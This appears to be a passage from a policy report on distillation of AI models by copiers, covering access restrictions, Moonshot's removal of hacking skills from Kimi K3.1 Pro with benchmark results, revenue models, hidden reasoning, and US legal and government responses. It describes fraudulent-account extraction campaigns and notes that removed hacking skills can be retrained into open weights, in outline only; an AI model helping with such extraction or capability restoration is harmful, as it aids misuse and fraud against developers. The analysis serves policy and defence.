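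In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and giving people easy access. Wildeford and Bearman suggest light identity checks for API customers as a compromise, with particular attention to those who send many requests. The checks would make it harder for resellers to open thousands of accounts, but a small security team could still sign up in minutes. They would be less effective against a copier who sets up a real company as a front, as MiniMax did.

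Wildeford and Bearman also note that several developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add to what available models already make possible. By that standard, a developer has little reason to keep restricting a model once a free one can do the same things. But the free model may have gained some of its abilities by copying other models, possibly including the same developer's public ones. A developer that restricts its best model and sells the next best widely may therefore shorten the time for which the restriction is useful.

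### Removing a skill before release

Moonshot tested how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit real software flaws, with and without the cyberattack material in its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
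| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). They also left it scoring below DeepSeek's model, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would extend the limit of cyber capability. By the marginal-risk standard, the full version would have given attackers new capability, as measured by this test, while the released version probably did not.

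The released model is still good at hacking, as AISI's tests showed. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot had removed cyber material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but wanted to keep the model's general programming skill. That skill probably helps with hacking too, as Anthropic's research on distilled students suggested. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the missing hacking skill back in.

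The cuts also affect defenders, who need to write exploits too. Moonshot argues that open weights improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. That is a fair argument for publishing the model, but those organisations now have a version that fails twice as often on this test.

Moonshot may have had another reason for the cuts. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically.

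### When restricting access pays

A hypothetical example can show when restricting access makes commercial sense. Suppose a developer earns R dollars a month from general release until an equally good model is free to download, and nothing after that. This takes L months without copying and L − C months with it. If the developer sells only to vetted users, copiers cannot access the model, but the developer keeps only a share s of the monthly income.

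General release earns R × (L − C)

Vetted release earns s × R × L

Vetted release earns more when C/L is greater than 1 − s. In other words, copying has to destroy a larger share of the lead than restriction destroys of the income. With a lead of eight months, the totals might be:

| Option | Monthly income | Total if copying costs 2 months | Total if copying costs 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | $100 million | $600 million | $200 million |
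| General release without the hacking skill | $90 million | $540 million | $180 million |
| Vetted users only | $30 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Restricting release to vetted users is worthwhile only when copying is severe. Removing the model's hacking ability is never worthwhile here, because copiers still want its other capabilities.

Restricting a model is worth less if copiers can get similar answers from a rival's model. Suppose a developer would lose six months of its lead to copying under general release, and restricting the model saves only three of those months. Vetted release then earns $30 million a month for five months, or $150 million, which is less than the $200 million from general release.

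Real leads are harder to interpret because they already include the effect of copying. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 lagged by 4.3 months on AISI's tests of narrow cyber skills. Suppose a developer has a lead of 4.3 months after copying and would keep 30% of its income by selling only to vetted users. Restriction would earn the developer more only if the lead without copying were longer than 4.3/0.3, or 14.3 months. Copying would therefore have to shorten the lead by more than ten months, and nobody has shown an effect that large.

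If vetted sales kept 80% of the income, however, the developer would need to lose only about 1.1 months to copying for restriction to be justified on income alone. Keeping that share could be realistic for a specialised security product sold mainly to banks and large software companies. Restriction is much harder to justify on income alone for a general model that millions of people use to write code.

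The calculation leaves out the harm attackers do with the model. Restriction benefits the public if the harm it prevents is greater than what customers lose by going without. The developer bears little of that harm, so a company that considers only its income will restrict too rarely.

### How much of the model's work to show

A user can confirm a flaw by running a working exploit that a model produces, but when the model finds no serious flaws in a program, the user can't tell whether it checked every part. Seeing the full reasoning would help, but it would also give anyone copying the model some of the best training data available. A provider could instead list the files the model examined and the tests it ran, with the results. The user could repeat those checks, and a copier would get less of the reasoning that connects them.

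Hiding a model's reasoning also affects researchers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning to hiding it, probably because it feared copying. Prominent early research on reasoning had been built on Gemini. Providers could still give full reasoning traces to vetted researchers and auditors, much as they give strong models to vetted defenders.

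Hiding reasoning can protect private information as well as prevent copying. Anthropic notes that Claude's reasoning can contain such information. Because the reasoning is encrypted, people who inspect a transcript can't see what is in it. One of the company's newer checks therefore also helps prevent a leaked transcript from exposing a customer's secrets.

Developers face a similar choice about publishing their defences. 许 reports that Anthropic described its safeguards partly to show other companies that effective protection is possible. But copiers can read the same description and learn which methods to avoid.

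### Why one company's defence depends on others

Copiers are often paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing their requests, which involved trillions of tokens, but it doesn't give the amount. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. The company argues that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences cost money and copiers bring in revenue. Anthropic wants credit for its restraint, so its account is self-interested, but the incentive it describes is real.

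A company that accepts these costs may still get little protection, because a copier can move to a less guarded rival, as Zhipu did. Suppose two providers have equally good models. Defending costs a provider 1 unit, including the lost sales, and a successful copy of either model costs each provider 5 units because it competes with both. The first provider's results are:

| | Second provider defends | Second provider doesn't defend |
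|---|---|---|
| First provider defends | −1 | −6 |
| First provider doesn't defend | −5 | −5 |

If the second provider defends its model, the first should too, because it gives up 1 to avoid losing 5. If the second doesn't, the first would lose 1 on its defence and still lose 5 to the copy. Both defending and neither defending are stable outcomes, so each company needs some assurance about what the other will do. This is harder to get with more providers, since one undefended model can be enough to make the copy.

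The example exaggerates the problem because real models differ. A copier who has to switch teachers may end up with one that lacks the skill they wanted. But in the experiments with language models, a weaker teacher was often just as good, especially for a small student.

Companies can help one another by sharing evidence about fraudulent accounts, but competitors that cooperate may break antitrust law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, proposes an exemption limited to this kind of cooperation, similar to an existing one for cybersecurity.

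### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts

Copyright offers developers little protection against distillation. A developer can own the copyright in its software, but a copier who sees only the model's answers never copies that software. The answers usually have no human author, and US copyright requires one. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court confirmed that rule. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or functional processes, which are a large part of what a student model learns. Sokhansanj considers patents equally unsuitable, because distillation doesn't by itself reproduce a patented method.

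Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers don't easily qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. The best precedent for developers may be *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. But those quotes came from a proprietary database, and Compulife also alleged that the defendants had copied its code.

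In July 2026, Sokhansanj accepted that the argument would be different if copiers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, which looks like a reasonable step to keep it secret, so a trade secret claim over recovered traces should be considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers. The developer would still have to prove who took the traces and that they contain a trade secret.

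Contract claims are more straightforward, since developers' terms of service often forbid customers from using answers to train competing models. Variant's *License to Distill* lists breach of contract among the claims a developer could bring. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for them. Collecting damages from a company in China could also be difficult. Wildeford and Bearman recommend suing the resellers, since some may be within reach of US courts even if the laboratories aren't.

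Breaking terms of service is not usually a computer crime in the United States. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as covering people who enter parts of a system they have no right to enter, but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see. Someone copying a model who returns under a false name after a ban is at greater legal risk. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get records from a public state website. Applying the law this way targets fraud and leaves honest customers alone, even if they train models on the outputs they buy.

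### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its policy in a memorandum called NSTM-4. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the White House promised to promote information sharing between developers, help them detect copying, and work with them on ways to hold copiers responsible. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls for specific penalties and a policy on the link between copying and access to advanced chips.

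The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess copying campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

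Critics think the bill's definition of copying is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write these terms and can change them at any time, so private contracts could determine whom the government punishes. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes would make the bill fairer without excusing most of the campaigns Anthropic describes, because those campaigns relied on false accounts.

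A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing copying by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. Widely adopted guidance could help with the coordination problem, but a provider that profits from copiers could ignore it.

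Wildeford and Bearman want stronger measures under existing law, such as adding the laboratories to the Entity List, which makes it hard for a company to buy controlled US technology. The government had not added any of them over distillation by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list and still collected millions of exchanges with Claude, so a listing alone doesn't prevent copying. It can limit the chips a company has for training, but it has no direct effect on resellers' accounts.

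The other measure is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets and could also cover resellers that support it. The government first used this law in February 2026. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that applying it to distillation would require a new interpretation of "trade secret". Sokhansanj objects to expanding the term because developers might later use the broader definition against ordinary competitors.

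### The case for permitting distillation

Distillation is common among American companies too. At the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and testified that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Michael Kratsios, who signed NSTM-4, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. A rule against distillation itself would therefore affect many companies that nobody accuses of fraud.

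Buyers benefit from the competition. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier. Distillation also helps smaller developers that lack the computing power or user data to train a comparable model from scratch. Sokhansanj warns that AI could otherwise become concentrated in a few companies that learn from everyone else but prevent others from learning from them.

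This argument is especially strong because frontier developers trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaints about copying alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. That history weakens the moral case for giving developers new rights over their models' answers, though it doesn't excuse fraud.

Permitting distillation could also reduce the money available for new frontier models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, thinks rivals can stay six to twelve months behind US companies while spending 5% to 10% as much. If that were right, a copier could charge prices that the original developer could not match. But Harrigan gives no basis for the figure, and copiers also spend heavily on their own training.

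Low prices may not last. The committee reports that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It adds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want, and recommends building one. American open-weight models would give buyers another cheap option, but attackers could download them too.

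Sokhansanj's main objection to strict rules is that nobody knows how much distillation improves a copier's models. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest of the three that Anthropic reported in February, yet DeepSeek built some of China's best models. That example is weaker now that Anthropic has reported a much larger DeepSeek campaign, in September, although a campaign's size doesn't show how much the copier's models improved. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to measure whether distillation increases dangerous skills and whether free models already offer the same help. If free models do, blocking copiers would protect developers' income without making attackers much less capable.
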